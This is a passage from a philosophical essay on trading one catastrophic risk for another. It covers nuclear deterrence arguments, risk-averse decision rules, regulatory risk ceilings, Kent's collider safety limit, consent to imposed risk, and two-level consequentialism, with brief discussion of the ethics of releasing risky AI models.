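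Kavka proposed his own rule, the disaster avoidance principle, for choosing between potential disasters under what he called two-dimensional uncertainty. Under this kind of uncertainty, the chooser has no reliable numbers for the values or the probabilities, but is confident about their order, such as which disaster is worse and which is more likely. Kavka held that it is then rational to choose the option with the lowest probability of any disaster, which in the table is deterrence.

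He also set a limit. If nuclear war is likely under deterrence, avoiding disaster altogether is "a rather forlorn hope", and making the disaster less severe becomes more important.

The principle gives the same answer as expected value if the two disasters are equally bad, and roughly the same answer if they are almost equally bad. It is much less plausible if one of them is extinction. People living under domination, or their grandchildren, might eventually free themselves. Even nuclear wars can differ enormously in how bad they are. On Pettigrew's illustrative figures, extinction would eliminate more than a million times as many years of human life as Parfit's war that kills 99% of humanity. Someone who treated the two as equally bad would accept a 10% chance of extinction to avoid an 11% chance of the survivable war.

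### Kavka's critics

Jeff McMahan used a different principle to argue for disarmament in his 1983 essay *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations*. He held that a policy is better if it makes a very bad outcome less likely, even if it makes a significantly less bad one more likely. This applies only if the rise in the second probability is not significantly larger than the fall in the first, and no other side effects outweigh the gain.

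With the numbers in the table, McMahan's principle does not support disarmament, because disarming would lower the chance of war by four points but raise the chance of domination by 17. If the chance of domination after disarmament were 8% instead of 20%, disarming would still lower the chance of war by four points but would raise the chance of domination by only five, and McMahan would presumably favour it. Kavka would still favour deterrence, because it has an 8% chance of disaster, against 9% for disarmament.

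Much therefore depends on the estimates. McMahan thought that deterrence carried a significant probability of nuclear war within about 30 years. Each side's most accurate missiles threatened the other's ability to retaliate, which gave both a reason to strike first, and false alarms were disturbingly frequent. If America disarmed, the Soviet Union would have no American missiles to destroy pre-emptively, and a false alarm could not lead to retaliation by mistake. McMahan accepted that the Soviets might then resort to nuclear blackmail, but he thought this would provoke the United States to rearm and frighten other countries into building weapons. He also thought that a large and hostile American population would be very hard to control. These arguments are plausible, but we can't use them to determine whether the chance of domination would be 8% or 20%.

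He also found a gap in Kavka's logic. If the chance of domination after disarmament is 6%, the four probabilities in the table stay in the same order, from least to most likely: war after disarmament, domination under deterrence, war under deterrence, and domination after disarmament. But the total chance of disaster is now 7% if the country disarms and 8% if it doesn't, so Kavka's principle favours disarmament. Someone who knows only the order can't tell which policy is more likely to avoid disaster.

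This objection seems correct, though it may not be fatal. Someone without precise figures might still be confident that domination after disarmament is far more likely than any of the other three. McMahan conceded that keeping deterrence might be rational if such domination were close to certain.

McMahan's deeper disagreement with Kavka was about how much worse a nuclear war would be than domination. War might end the human race, and McMahan thought it of the utmost moral importance that future generations exist. In terms of expected value, a modest chance of extinction is enough to decide the matter. If one nuclear war in ten caused extinction, and extinction were 100 times as bad as domination, war would be at least ten times as bad on average, well above the 4.25 times required. Kavka's principle leaves out this difference in severity, so I think it is unsuitable when only one of the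 disasters could be extinction.

Both men thought that a smaller arsenal might be better than the superpowers' existing policies. McMahan suggested that it could lower the chance of war without weakening deterrence. If so, it would be better than the existing policy under any sensible rule, and it would be worth looking for such an option before arguing about which rule to use.

In *Moral philosophy and nuclear deterrence*, the philosopher Douglas Lackey (1986) questioned whether people should treat the probabilities as unknown. He was reviewing a book by Anthony Kenny, who held that the risks of deterrence far outweighed the risks of abandoning it. Lackey complained that Kenny considered how bad the outcomes were but not how likely, and so had no answer to people who thought nuclear war was unlikely with deterrence and nearly certain without it. Lackey thought it better to argue at length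 that such estimates were false than to say nobody knew the probabilities.

Lackey also pointed out that the main purpose of deterrence is to prevent nuclear war, so the proper comparison is between different ways of preventing it. If he is right, the choice is close to the simple case with two outcomes, and every rule that takes account of probabilities favours the policy with the lowest chance of war. The remaining dispute is about facts. *The Myth of Just Nuclear Deterrence* (2023) argues that governments have focused so heavily on preventing a deliberate attack, by keeping large arsenals and missiles ready to fire, that they have raised the risk of war by accident or mistake. The political scientist Scott Sagan, in *Just and Unjust Nuclear Deterrence*, opposes unilateral American disarmament but compares relying on deterrence to walking across thin ice. On either view, deterrence trades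 one risk of nuclear war for another.

### Judging options by their worst plausible probabilities

As *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* points out, very few real decisions come with known probabilities. But people can often give a range even when they can't defend a single number.

One way to use a range of probabilities is to calculate each option's expected value with the least favourable plausible probabilities, then choose the option with the highest result. Economists call this maxmin expected utility. Unlike maximin, it accounts for how likely the worst outcome is. *Worst Case Scenario Thinking in a Dangerous World* recommends it when probabilities are contested and survival matters most.

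In the deterrence example, we can assign 100 units of harm to nuclear war and 20 to domination. The chance of war under deterrence is probably 5% but could be from 2% to 8%. The chance of domination after disarmament is probably 20% but could be from 5% to 50%. The other two probabilities stay at 3% and 1%.

| Policy | Expected harm, best estimates | Expected harm, worst plausible probabilities |
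|---|---|---|
| Keep deterrence | 5.6 | 8.6 |
| Disarm | 5.0 | 11.0 |

For disarmament, the worst case is 1% × 100 + 50% × 20 = 11. The best estimates slightly favour disarmament, but the worst plausible probabilities favour deterrence, because the consequences of disarmament are much more uncertain. Ben-Haim similarly says in *Uncertainty and Deterrence* that a military planner may pick the option that looks less attractive if its outcome is less uncertain.

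The weakness of this rule is that its result depends only on the ends of the ranges. If the highest plausible chance of domination were 35%, the worst case for disarmament would be 8.0 and the rule would favour disarming. Because the rule does not define what counts as plausible, one alarmed expert can reverse the decision by widening a range. A policy that almost certainly carries a 2% risk of war, but might carry 8%, also gets the same score as one that certainly carries 8%.

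The rule does not always discourage risky action either. Suppose the baseline risk of catastrophe is between 5% and 30%, and an action would cut it by a tenth but add a risk of between 0.1% and 1%. The worst plausible total is 30% without the action and about 27.7% with it, so the rule favours acting. But someone who assumed the lowest baseline risk and the highest added risk would refuse, because acting would then raise the total from 5% to about 5.5%.

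People can also disagree about which bad case to guard against. Kavka considered a milder form of deterrence in which a country would retaliate only against military and economic targets far from cities. He admitted that nobody knows whether this would deter an attack equally well. But he thought deterrence had to work every time, including against a future leader less cautious than the Soviets, and he saw this as a reason to keep the stronger threat. Sagan worries instead that an enemy today might dismiss a threat to kill millions of civilians as a bluff, so he would rather threaten its armed forces and its leaders.

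A stricter approach is to make avoiding the worst outcome the first priority and consider everything else afterwards. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* extends earlier proofs that such rules conflict with other reasonable principles of choice, and shows that the conflict remains even if nobody can assign probabilities. The problem is easy to see when there are probabilities, because someone whose first priority was to make nuclear war less likely would accept guaranteed domination to cut the chance of war from 1% to 0.999%.

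For most trades, the practical course is probably to calculate the result across the whole range and report where the answer changes. In the deterrence example, with everything else held at its best estimate, disarmament is better if the chance of domination afterward is below 23%. People can then argue about whether the chance is that low, which is easier than arguing about which decision rule is rational.

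### When something is worse than extinction

In the simple case, risk aversion could never count against survival, because catastrophe was the worst thing that could happen. Pettigrew considers a worse outcome, in which humanity survives for a billion years in misery, for instance because a small oligarchy has enslaved almost everyone. Efforts to give humanity a long and happy future could also make this outcome more likely, since they might make the future long without making it happy.

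He assigns these values and probabilities, which he admits are very speculative. One unit is a year of extraordinarily happy human life:

| Future | Value | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in a million |
| Long but mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10¹³ | nearly all the rest |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁶ | 1 in a thousand |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in a billion |

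A donor can give to a charity that works for a long happy future, give to one that works for a painless end to humanity, or do nothing. Giving to the first charity makes extinction very slightly less likely and each of the other futures very slightly more likely. It raises the chance of the happy future three times as much as the chance of the miserable one. On expected value, this is a good use of the money.

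Pettigrew then applies Buchak's rule with R(p) = pⁿ. If n is greater than 1.5, the charity working for extinction ranks first, doing nothing second, and the charity working for a happy future last. An n of 1.5 is only moderate risk aversion, at which the birdwatcher would be about as happy with 35 species for certain as with a 50% chance of 100.

The result comes from the shape of R. At n = 1.5, a small increase in a one-in-a-million chance of the best future counts only a thousandth as much as an equal increase in the chance of the worst. Raising the chance of happiness by three times as much does not come close to making up for this. The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that a long happy future is so unlikely. If it were as likely as not, the same risk-averse donor should support the charity working for it.

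Pettigrew then extends the conclusion to donors who aren't risk-averse themselves. Buchak holds that when we choose for other people without knowing their attitude to risk, we should assume the most cautious attitude that is reasonable. Pettigrew thinks this is too strong, since it would apply even if only one person in a million were that cautious. But he agrees that cautious people should get extra weight when a choice might harm them. He imagines eight climbers roped together, whose leader has to decide for everyone whether to attempt a dangerous section. Five would go on and three would turn back, and he thinks the leader should turn back. Most people are risk-averse, so a donor deciding for future generations might have to be risk-averse too.

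Few people will accept that they should work for human extinction. In the abstract of a later version, *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew says he is agnostic about what to conclude. He expects many readers to decide that something is wrong with judging actions by their consequences, or with how the argument measures value.

One way to change the measure is to assume that art, science and other achievements make a happy future better without making a miserable one correspondingly worse. This could reverse the result, but with Pettigrew's probabilities and n = 1.5, the happy future would have to be about 600 times as good as the miserable one is bad before the charity working for the happy future came out best. Pettigrew finds changes like this somewhat ad hoc.

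Other critics could reject Buchak's rule because the caution it allows can apparently lead to a worse result whatever happens. Suppose the birdwatcher makes two trips. On the second, she can again see 49 new species for certain, or take a gamble that yields 100 exactly when the first gamble yields none. If she chooses the sure thing both times, she sees 98 species. If she gambles both times, she is certain to see 100. Pettigrew replies that if she knows about both trips in advance, she will plan them together and take both gambles, and that if she doesn't know, her choices are not irrational. This is a good reply for one birdwatcher, but it is less reassuring when different governments and companies make the choices and nobody plans them together.

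The step from the donor's risk attitude to everyone else's is also open to doubt. Future people may be less risk-averse than we are, although Pettigrew replies that those who end up in the miserable future have the strongest claim to be heard. And which people will exist depends on what we do now, so it is unclear how a donor could owe particular future people a choice that suits their attitude to risk.

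Buchak herself reached a different conclusion. According to Pettigrew, she argued in a 2019 lecture that her rule requires us to reduce the chance of extinction if we have to choose between that and improving the health of people alive today. The rule therefore favours extinction only when combined with a possible future worse than extinction and a very small chance of a wonderful one. Anyone assessing a risk-for-risk trade should check whether the action makes a future worse than extinction more likely. An action that prevents war by giving one government permanent control over everyone might do so.

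### Ignoring tiny probabilities

One could also reply to Pettigrew that a one-in-a-billion chance of a miserable future is small enough to ignore. If we ignore it, extinction becomes the worst outcome again. The charity working for a happy future then moves probability only from the worst outcome to better ones, so even a very risk-averse donor should support it.

Mathematicians have proposed cut-offs like this since the eighteenth century. The Comte de Buffon suggested treating any probability below one in 10,000 as zero. He reasoned that a healthy 56-year-old man had roughly that chance of dying within the next day and didn't worry about it. Émile Borel later suggested one in a million for ordinary human affairs. In 2019, the philosopher Bradley Monton set his own limit far lower, at about one in two quadrillion.

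The reason for ignoring very small probabilities is to stop tiny chances of enormous benefits from dominating every decision. In one of Pettigrew's examples, a donation to buy mosquito nets has a 90% chance of saving ten children, who would each live another 70 years, so the expected gain is 630 years of life. The same money given to prevent extinction might lower its probability by only one in a million billion, but so many future lives are at stake that the expected gain is about 9,000 years. Someone who ignores such small probabilities would buy the nets despite the smaller expected gain.

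An added risk of 0.3% is 30 times Buffon's cut-off and 3,000 times Borel's, so it is too large to ignore under either. The benefit in the running example, about half a percentage point added to the chance of survival, is also well above both. These proposals therefore make no difference to trades measured in parts in a thousand. They would matter for something like a particle collider, if the risk is as small as physicists say.

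Even there, it isn't obvious which probability to compare with the cut-off. A donation in Pettigrew's example changes each probability by less than one in a billion. If the cut-off applies to that change rather than to the probability of the outcome, the donor can ignore the effect of every donation, and all three options are equally good. A cut-off that applies to each action separately is also easy to abuse. A company could divide a project with a 0.3% risk into 3,000 steps, each with a risk of about one in a million, and dismiss each risk separately. The cut-off should at least apply to the whole project.

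It should also apply to the risk after allowing for mistakes in the safety argument. In the earlier example, this raised the risk from a claimed one in a billion to about one in 3,600. Buffon would have ignored the first figure but not the second.

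## Ceilings on risk and the consent of those exposed

A ceiling on risk is the level above which a risk is too large to take, whatever the benefits. It differs from a cut-off, below which a risk is too small to consider. Regulators have set ceilings for nuclear plants, workplaces and aircraft for decades, but those limits are hard to apply to catastrophic risks. A ceiling also doesn't determine whether anyone may impose even a small risk on people who haven't agreed to it.

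### How regulators limit risk

In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted two goals for nuclear power plants. Reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to an average nearby resident's risk of prompt death from other accidents. Running the plant should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes. At the time, an American had roughly a 1 in 2,000 chance of dying in an accident each year and a 1 in 500 chance of dying of cancer, so the goals limit the added risks to about 1 in 2 million and 1 in 500,000 a year. The goals are policy, not regulation, though they have influenced the agency's rules. The NRC's fact sheet *reactor risk* still includes the cancer goal.

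Britain sets ceilings on risk and also requires reductions below them. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), the Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplace safety, divided risks into three bands. A yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, is normally unacceptable whatever the benefits. Below about one in a million, regulators don't usually ask for further action. Between these levels, a risk is tolerable only if whoever creates it has made it "as low as reasonably practicable".

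That phrase goes back to a 1949 court case about a miner who died when part of a tunnel collapsed. An employer may leave out a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. Suppose a precaution would cut each of 100 workers' yearly risk of death from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 4,000. It would save 0.025 lives a year, worth £50,000 if a life is worth £2 million. An ordinary cost-benefit test would require the employer to spend up to £50,000 a year on it, but if "grossly disproportionate" means three times the benefit, the limit rises to £150,000.

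The best-known aviation limit is one in a billion per flight-hour for any single type of failure that would cause a catastrophic accident. Engineers derived it from the safety record. Serious accidents used to happen about once per million flight-hours, and faults in the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of them, or one per ten million flight-hours. Engineers assumed that a large aircraft has about 100 possible failures of this kind and allowed each a hundredth of that rate, which is one in a billion. The US Federal Aviation Administration revised the underlying rule in 2024 but kept the limit.

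| Limit | What it covers | Level |
|---|---|---|
| US nuclear goal, prompt death | An average person near one plant | About 1 in 2 million a year |
| US nuclear goal, cancer | People near one plant | About 1 in 500,000 a year |
| Britain, highest tolerable risk | One worker | 1 in 1,000 a year |
| Britain, highest tolerable risk | One member of the public | 1 in 10,000 a year |
| Britain, little further action required | One person | 1 in a million a year |
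| Aviation | One type of catastrophic failure | 1 in a billion per flight-hour |

Nobody can test an aircraft for a billion hours, so the aviation figure comes from an argument, which can be flawed. Boeing's safety assessment of the 737 MAX assumed that pilots would react quickly and correctly if the flight-control software malfunctioned. Two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people.

### The American rule changes

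American nuclear rules limit the radiation dose anyone can receive, and a principle called "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA) requires doses to be kept as far below those limits as is practical, as the Los Angeles Times' *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a landmark radiation* (2026) explains. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to reconsider the principle, and on 15 July 2026 the agency proposed to drop it. The change could take effect early in 2027, according to WXXI News' *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026).

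Ho Nieh, who chairs the NRC, compared ALARA to telling drivers that the speed limit is 55 miles per hour but that they must also drive as slowly as reasonably achievable. He argued that reactor designers can't tell when they have done enough. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a watchdog group, replied that removing the principle would take away companies' incentive to maintain the practices that protect workers and the public.

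The limits stay at 5 rem a year for workers and 0.1 rem for the public (a rem is a unit of radiation dose). National Law Review's *NRC Proposes Removing ALARA from Radiation Protection Rules* (2026) describes them as unchanged, though some workers could receive higher doses in special circumstances. However, Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026) lists higher thresholds for public doses and for releases from plants among the changes.

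The NRC also considered setting a dose below which radiation counts as safe, but decided that the evidence did not support one. It kept the linear no-threshold model, in which the risk of cancer rises in proportion to the dose and no dose is entirely safe. On a standard estimate, 100 rem adds about 5 percentage points to a person's risk of fatal cancer. A year at the public limit of 0.1 rem would then add a risk of about 1 in 20,000, which is 25 times the 1986 cancer goal. ALARA helped keep actual doses down. Nieh has a point about ambiguity, but if no dose is entirely safe, there is still a reason to go below the limit.

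Part 53, a separate licensing rule for new reactors, became final in March 2026. It keeps some fixed limits, such as 25 rem over two hours for a person at the edge of the site during an accident that the design must be able to withstand (Morgan Lewis, *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors*, 2026). But applicants also propose their own measures of overall risk and the levels they intend to meet (Mondaq, *Navigating Nuclear: What Part 53 Previews for Future Rulemakings*).

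### Would the nuclear goal allow a part in a thousand?

The nuclear goal is 0.1% of another risk that is already small, so it does not amount to official approval for risks of one in a thousand. For an average person living near the plant, extinction would be at least as bad as dying in a reactor accident. An action with a 0.3% chance of causing extinction this year would carry about 6,000 times the risk allowed for prompt deaths.

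Someone could instead apply the goal to catastrophes, so that an action may add at most 0.1% of the baseline risk of catastrophe. With the running example's baseline of 20%, the limit is 0.02%, and the action's 0.3% is still 15 times the limit. Strangely, this version also lets people add more risk when the world is more dangerous, even if their action protects nobody. If the only other danger were the natural one that Ord put at about 1 in 10,000 per century, the limit would be one in ten million.

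A limit on each person's risk also doesn't distinguish separate deaths from the loss of everyone. If 8 billion people each faced an independent risk of 1 in 2 million a year, about 4,000 would die each year and humanity would survive. If the same risk to each person came from a single event that would kill everyone, there would be a 1 in 2 million chance of human extinction each year. Regulators therefore treat societal risk, the chance of an event with many deaths, separately from individual risk. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) applies this distinction to AI.

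Limits on societal risk come closer to what is required, but they were written for much smaller disasters. Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its probability exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. If a disaster with ten times the deaths must be ten times less likely, extending that figure to 8 billion deaths gives a limit of about 1 in 800 billion a year. The Netherlands has used a stricter rule for hazardous industrial sites, under which ten times the deaths requires a hundredth of the probability. Extending that rule gives a limit of about 10⁻²³ a year. The two results differ by nearly 11 orders of magnitude, so an extrapolated ceiling depends mostly on how much worse one assumes large disasters are.

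### Kent's limit for particle colliders

In 2002 the physicist Adrian Kent, who had criticized collider safety reports, made an extrapolation of this type from British rules for the disposal of solid nuclear waste. The rules required the yearly risk of serious harm to the people most exposed to always stay below 1 in 100,000, and operators had to keep reducing it until it was below 1 in a million. Kent estimated that such an accident would typically kill about five people.

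A one-in-a-million chance of killing five people is 0.000005 expected deaths a year. Dividing that by the world's population at the time gives

0.000005 / 6,000,000,000 ≈ 10⁻¹⁵

If a yearly risk of one in a million is too much when five lives are at stake, a yearly risk of 10⁻¹⁵ is too much when everyone's life is at stake. This calculation assumes that a disaster is at least as bad as the same number of separate deaths. Kent thought people are normally averse to risk, which would make the disaster worse and the limit stricter. The earlier bound on the risk from RHIC, the collider at Brookhaven, was two in a billion a year, about two million times this limit.

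Counting future generations lowers the limit to about 10⁻²². Kent supposed that Earth could support 10 billion people at a time for another billion years, with each person living for a century. Extinction would then mean the loss of about 10¹⁷ lives, ten million times as many as he had counted before. He admitted that this step was controversial, and that nobody knew whether most people thought extinction would be far worse than losing almost everyone. In 2019 the psychologists Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber asked people to compare peace, a disaster that kills 80% of humanity and one that kills everyone. Without further prompting, only about a quarter saw a bigger difference between the two disasters than between peace and the smaller disaster.

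Kent's starting point is stricter than the rules. The rules limited the risk to each person in the most exposed group, which could include a few hundred people. If 300 people each faced a one-in-a-million risk, there would be 0.0003 expected deaths a year, 60 times as many as he assumed. Operators could also stop reducing the risk once it reached one in a million, but the ceiling they could not exceed was ten times higher. Using the larger group and that ceiling gives a collider limit of about 5 × 10⁻¹³ a year. That is 500 times looser than his limit, but the RHIC bound still exceeds it by a factor of about 4,000.

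The leader of the safety panel at CERN told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the bound by the number of people on Earth. Kent replied that the bound allowed up to 120 expected deaths over RHIC's ten-year run, and that no government would have authorised the experiment if it had been certain to kill 120 people. He guessed that most people would tolerate fewer than about ten. Here he takes account of the experiment's benefits, which his calculation from waste disposal leaves out, but the limit he implies is much looser. Ten expected deaths over ten years corresponds to a risk of about 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ a year, more than 100,000 times his figure of 10⁻¹⁵. Kent accepted that some ways of weighing the benefits might show 10⁻¹⁵ to be too strict, but said that physicists would then have to argue that the risk was worth taking, instead of calling it negligible.

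Other critics told Kent that limits like his would halt progress. He thought it was too early to say so, because nobody had tried very hard to meet them. More theoretical work and some cautious early experiments could probably have lowered the RHIC bound a great deal. If researchers could not show that a future experiment was safe enough, he was willing to see them postpone or abandon it.

### When refusing is dangerous too

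Most safety ceilings assume that turning a project down is fairly safe. This was true of RHIC. If Brookhaven had cancelled it, physicists would have lost some knowledge, but nobody would have died. Even in ordinary regulation, though, turning a project down can be dangerous. If a nuclear plant never opens, a coal plant may keep running, and coal kills far more people per unit of electricity.

When the baseline risk is large, the assumption fails completely. The added risk of 0.3% in the running example is three trillion times Kent's yearly limit, yet refusing the action leaves the total risk at 20% instead of 19.49%. If a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people, refusing leads to about 40 million more expected deaths than acting. Kent justified his ceiling by counting expected deaths, and by that count the action his ceiling forbids is better than refusing.

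Kent considered the argument that a new risk is acceptable if it is small compared with the risks we already face. Some people at CERN and Brookhaven had discussed an "asteroid test", which would allow an artificial risk of extinction below about one in a billion a year, roughly the risk from large asteroids. Kent did not see why one danger should excuse another. If an industry killed 10,000 people a year who had never agreed to the risk, he wrote, few would forgive it on the grounds that so many other people die of natural causes. This is also a good objection to a relative goal like the NRC's when applied to the whole world. About 60 million people die each year, so the industry would raise the death rate by less than 0.02% and pass a 0.1% test.

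But Kent's industry does nothing to reduce the other deaths, whereas a risk-for-risk trade is supposed to reduce the danger it is compared with. We judge many medical treatments by weighing their risks against the danger they reduce. A drug that kills one patient in a hundred would be unacceptable for a headache, but it could be an excellent treatment for a disease that kills half of those who have it.

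A ceiling therefore makes most sense for actions that do little to prevent catastrophe. For example, Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, considers the release of a new AI model as a useful product. A one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, which he considers a very large expected loss for a single product. He doesn't treat the calculation as decisive, because decision theorists still disagree about multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a much higher risk of extinction from AI, 2%, because he hopes that AI will reduce other dangers. Häggström thinks that developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a model. The same burden of proof could apply to anyone who claims an exemption from a ceiling because their project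 makes the world safer.

### Whether a lower total gives anyone the right

An action that lowers the total risk of catastrophe can still wrong the people it exposes to risk if they haven't consented. Suppose an operation has a 0.3% chance of killing a patient with a dangerous disease but improves their overall chance of survival. A surgeon who operated after the patient had refused would still wrong them. In an emergency, doctors may treat an unconscious patient who cannot be asked, but that exception doesn't apply to humanity as a whole, because people can be asked.

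Häggström starts with a taxi driver who asks a family whether he should try to jump a canal bridge as it opens, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Unlike the driver, Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has asked few or none of the 8 billion people whose lives his company might put at risk.

The philosopher Robert Nozick gave this objection a foundation in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He treated rights as constraints on what anyone may do to a person, even for the greater good of others, because each person has only one life and gains nothing when it is sacrificed for someone else. He also saw that this view makes it hard to decide whether people may do something with a one-in-a-million chance of killing someone. Forbidding every such action would rule out driving, so he considered allowing some risky actions as long as those who take them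 compensate the people they harm.

Nobody can be compensated after a catastrophe that kills everyone, so compensation would have to come in advance, and it would be expensive. If a life is valued at $10 million, roughly the figure that American agencies use, compensation for a 0.3% risk of death would be $30,000 per person, or about $10 trillion for the United States alone. Someone making a risk-for-risk trade can answer that people are compensated with greater safety. This is a fair answer if they do become safer, but it doesn't remove the need for consent, since the patient who refused the operation would also have become safer.

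Nozick left the hardest case open, saying in a footnote that he hoped to avoid the question of whether rights are absolute or may be violated to prevent "catastrophic moral horror". A 20% baseline risk of catastrophe seems to raise that question.

Sven Ove Hansson, a Swedish philosopher of risk, proposed a different test in 2003. Under it, everyone has a right not to have risks imposed on them, but others may override that right if the risk is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Driving can pass this test because drivers endanger one another but all get to travel. Kent's industry fails it unless the people it endangers get something comparable in return.

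In *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), Johann Frick also looked for a test that every affected person could accept. Contractualists hold that an action is wrong if somebody could reasonably reject the principle that permits it. In one of Frick's examples, a virus will kill a million children unless they receive one of two vaccines. The first would save them all but leave each of them with a paralysed leg. The second would give each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of complete protection and otherwise do nothing, so about 1,000 children would die. Frick thinks we may choose the second because, before the outcomes are known, it is the better choice for every child.

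Some contractualists think we should instead look at how people actually end up. A child who dies can then complain that the first vaccine would have saved their life, and this complaint is stronger than any about a paralysed leg. But this rule makes it hard to justify even ordinary air travel, since the few people who die in crashes lose far more than any single passenger gains.

Extinction would affect everyone, but lowering its total risk doesn't benefit everyone equally, so Frick's view may favour risk-for-risk trades less than it seems to. Suppose the 20% baseline risk is spread evenly over this century, while the added risk comes immediately. Someone with ten years left to live takes on the whole 0.3% but gets only about a tenth of the 0.75-point reduction, so their own risk of dying in a catastrophe goes up. Someone with 80 years left gets a reduction of about 0.6 points, so their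 overall risk goes down. The two effects cancel for someone with about 40 years left, which is the average for people alive today on Bostrom's figure. A trade that makes humanity safer could therefore make a large share of the people now living less safe. They might still accept it for the sake of their grandchildren, but it would not improve every person's own chance of survival.

Frick also requires that every stage of a plan be justifiable to each person. Suppose a lottery picks a few people for fatal medical experiments that will save many more lives. Before the draw, the plan improves everyone's chance of survival, but afterwards the researchers have to kill particular people who gain nothing. A real programme can have the same problem. Even if American nuclear tests made the world safer overall, the people who lived nearest to the Castle Bravo test bore much more of the danger than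 most, and the planners knew who lived there.

### Causing a catastrophe and failing to prevent one

Many people think killing someone is worse than letting someone die. The philosopher Philippa Foot imagined a driver hurrying to rescue five people. It seems permissible for the driver to leave one other person to die on the way, because the driver can't save everyone. But it doesn't seem permissible to drive over someone trapped on the road, even though one person dies and five survive in both cases.

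A risk-for-risk trade has the same asymmetry. If the action goes wrong, the people who took it caused the catastrophe, whereas if they refuse and something else destroys humanity, they only failed to prevent it. Suppose that causing a catastrophe is w times as bad as failing to prevent one. The formula for unequal catastrophes in the opening example works here as well, with w in place of k:

break-even risk = D / (w − 1 + S + D)

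The added risk of 0.3% is barely acceptable when w is about 2.7. Someone who thinks causing a catastrophe is three times as bad as allowing one should refuse the added risk, even though refusing makes a catastrophe more likely.

Nozick would probably reject this weighting, since he didn't think rights should be traded off at a fixed rate. But a ban on causing any risk of death isn't plausible either. We let ambulances drive fast even though they sometimes hit pedestrians on their way to save patients. The pedestrians may also need an ambulance one day, so the practice passes Hansson's test. Foot's driver is different because the person on the road is certain to die and gains nothing.

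The distinction also depends on who created the baseline risk. A country that helped start an arms race is partly responsible for the danger of war, so it is choosing between two ways of causing harm. In that case, w should be closer to 1. A company that helped create the baseline risk can't use this argument to justify taking another risk, because it would be relying on its own earlier misconduct.

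A government has a duty to protect its citizens, so letting a preventable disaster happen is a serious failure even if the government did nothing to cause it. It also has some authority to impose risks on its citizens, as when it approves a vaccine or a power plant. A private company has much less of this duty and authority. The same action could therefore be permissible for an elected government and wrong for a company, although neither has authority over people in other countries.

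### Vetoes, votes and public opinion

If every person affected had to consent, almost no large project could go ahead. Häggström reports Hansson's 2006 argument that people haven't given informed consent in the medical sense unless each of them can opt out. When a project affects everyone, a single refusal would stop it. If each of 8 billion people had a one-in-a-billion chance of objecting, the chance that nobody objected would be only 0.03%. Häggström notes that such a veto would have stopped the technological progress that made much of the world rich.

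A veto would not protect people from unwanted risk either. Nobody consented to the 20% baseline, and someone who wants the action could just as reasonably veto doing nothing, so both options could be vetoed. Counting only objections to new actions avoids this deadlock by favouring whatever is already happening, which in this example is the more dangerous option.

Häggström concludes that informed consent in the medical sense is the wrong model, but that AI companies still need collective, democratic consent. That would take elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it, and he wrote in August 2025 that nothing like this existed. An election gives a decision much more legitimacy than a company's own judgement, though the losing side still has to live with the risk. A US election would also leave out the roughly 96% of humanity who aren't American. Ord complained that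 a few scientists in one country decided for everybody when they carried out the first atomic test. His complaint would apply in a weaker form if one country's voters decided for everybody.

There is little evidence about how much catastrophic risk the public would accept. In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to infer attitudes to ordinary risks from people's behavior. He estimated that, for the same benefit, people accept about 1,000 times as much risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, as from those imposed on them. Nuclear workers may be an example of the same difference. Their annual dose limit of 5 rem is 50 times the public's, and a year at that limit would add roughly a 0.25% risk of fatal cancer, but they choose the job and are paid for it.

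*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* criticises efforts to govern AI for largely omitting discussion of how much risk society has agreed to tolerate. Companies have written thresholds into their safety policies, but they chose those thresholds themselves. Kent suggested in 2002 that it would be interesting to learn what people thought of Compton's three-in-a-million risk of igniting the atmosphere.

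The answers to a survey like this would probably depend on how much of the trade-off it described. People asked only whether they would accept a 0.3% chance of extinction wouldn't be told that they already face a 20% chance. If the question were instead whether to lower the risk from 20% to 19.49%, they wouldn't be told who causes the added risk or when it arrives. A fair survey would have to include all of this and ask whether people trust the numbers.

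## Following a fixed rule instead of one's own calculation

People also have reason to distrust numbers they produced themselves. Suppose the managers of a company work through the running example, find that their project would lower the total risk of catastrophe from 20% to 19.49%, and care only about the outcome. By their calculation, they should go ahead. But if most people who reach such a result have made a mistake, the world might be safer if everyone followed a fixed rule, such as never gambling with everyone's lives, even when their own calculation favoured an exception.

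### Two levels of moral thinking

In *Moral Thinking* (1981), the British philosopher R. M. Hare explained how someone who cares only about consequences could accept such a rule. He separated two levels of thinking. At the intuitive level, people follow fairly simple principles they learned earlier, such as keeping promises and not killing, without working out the consequences each time. At the critical level, they ask which principles would have the best consequences if people accepted them, and what to do when principles conflict. Philosophers call this two-level consequentialism.

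Hare imagined an archangel with superhuman knowledge and no bias in its own favour. It would not need everyday principles, because it could work out the best action every time. Human beings have limited time and information, and they easily convince themselves that whatever suits them is right. For them, a principle is worth having if the harm from the mistakes it prevents outweighs the good it rules out.

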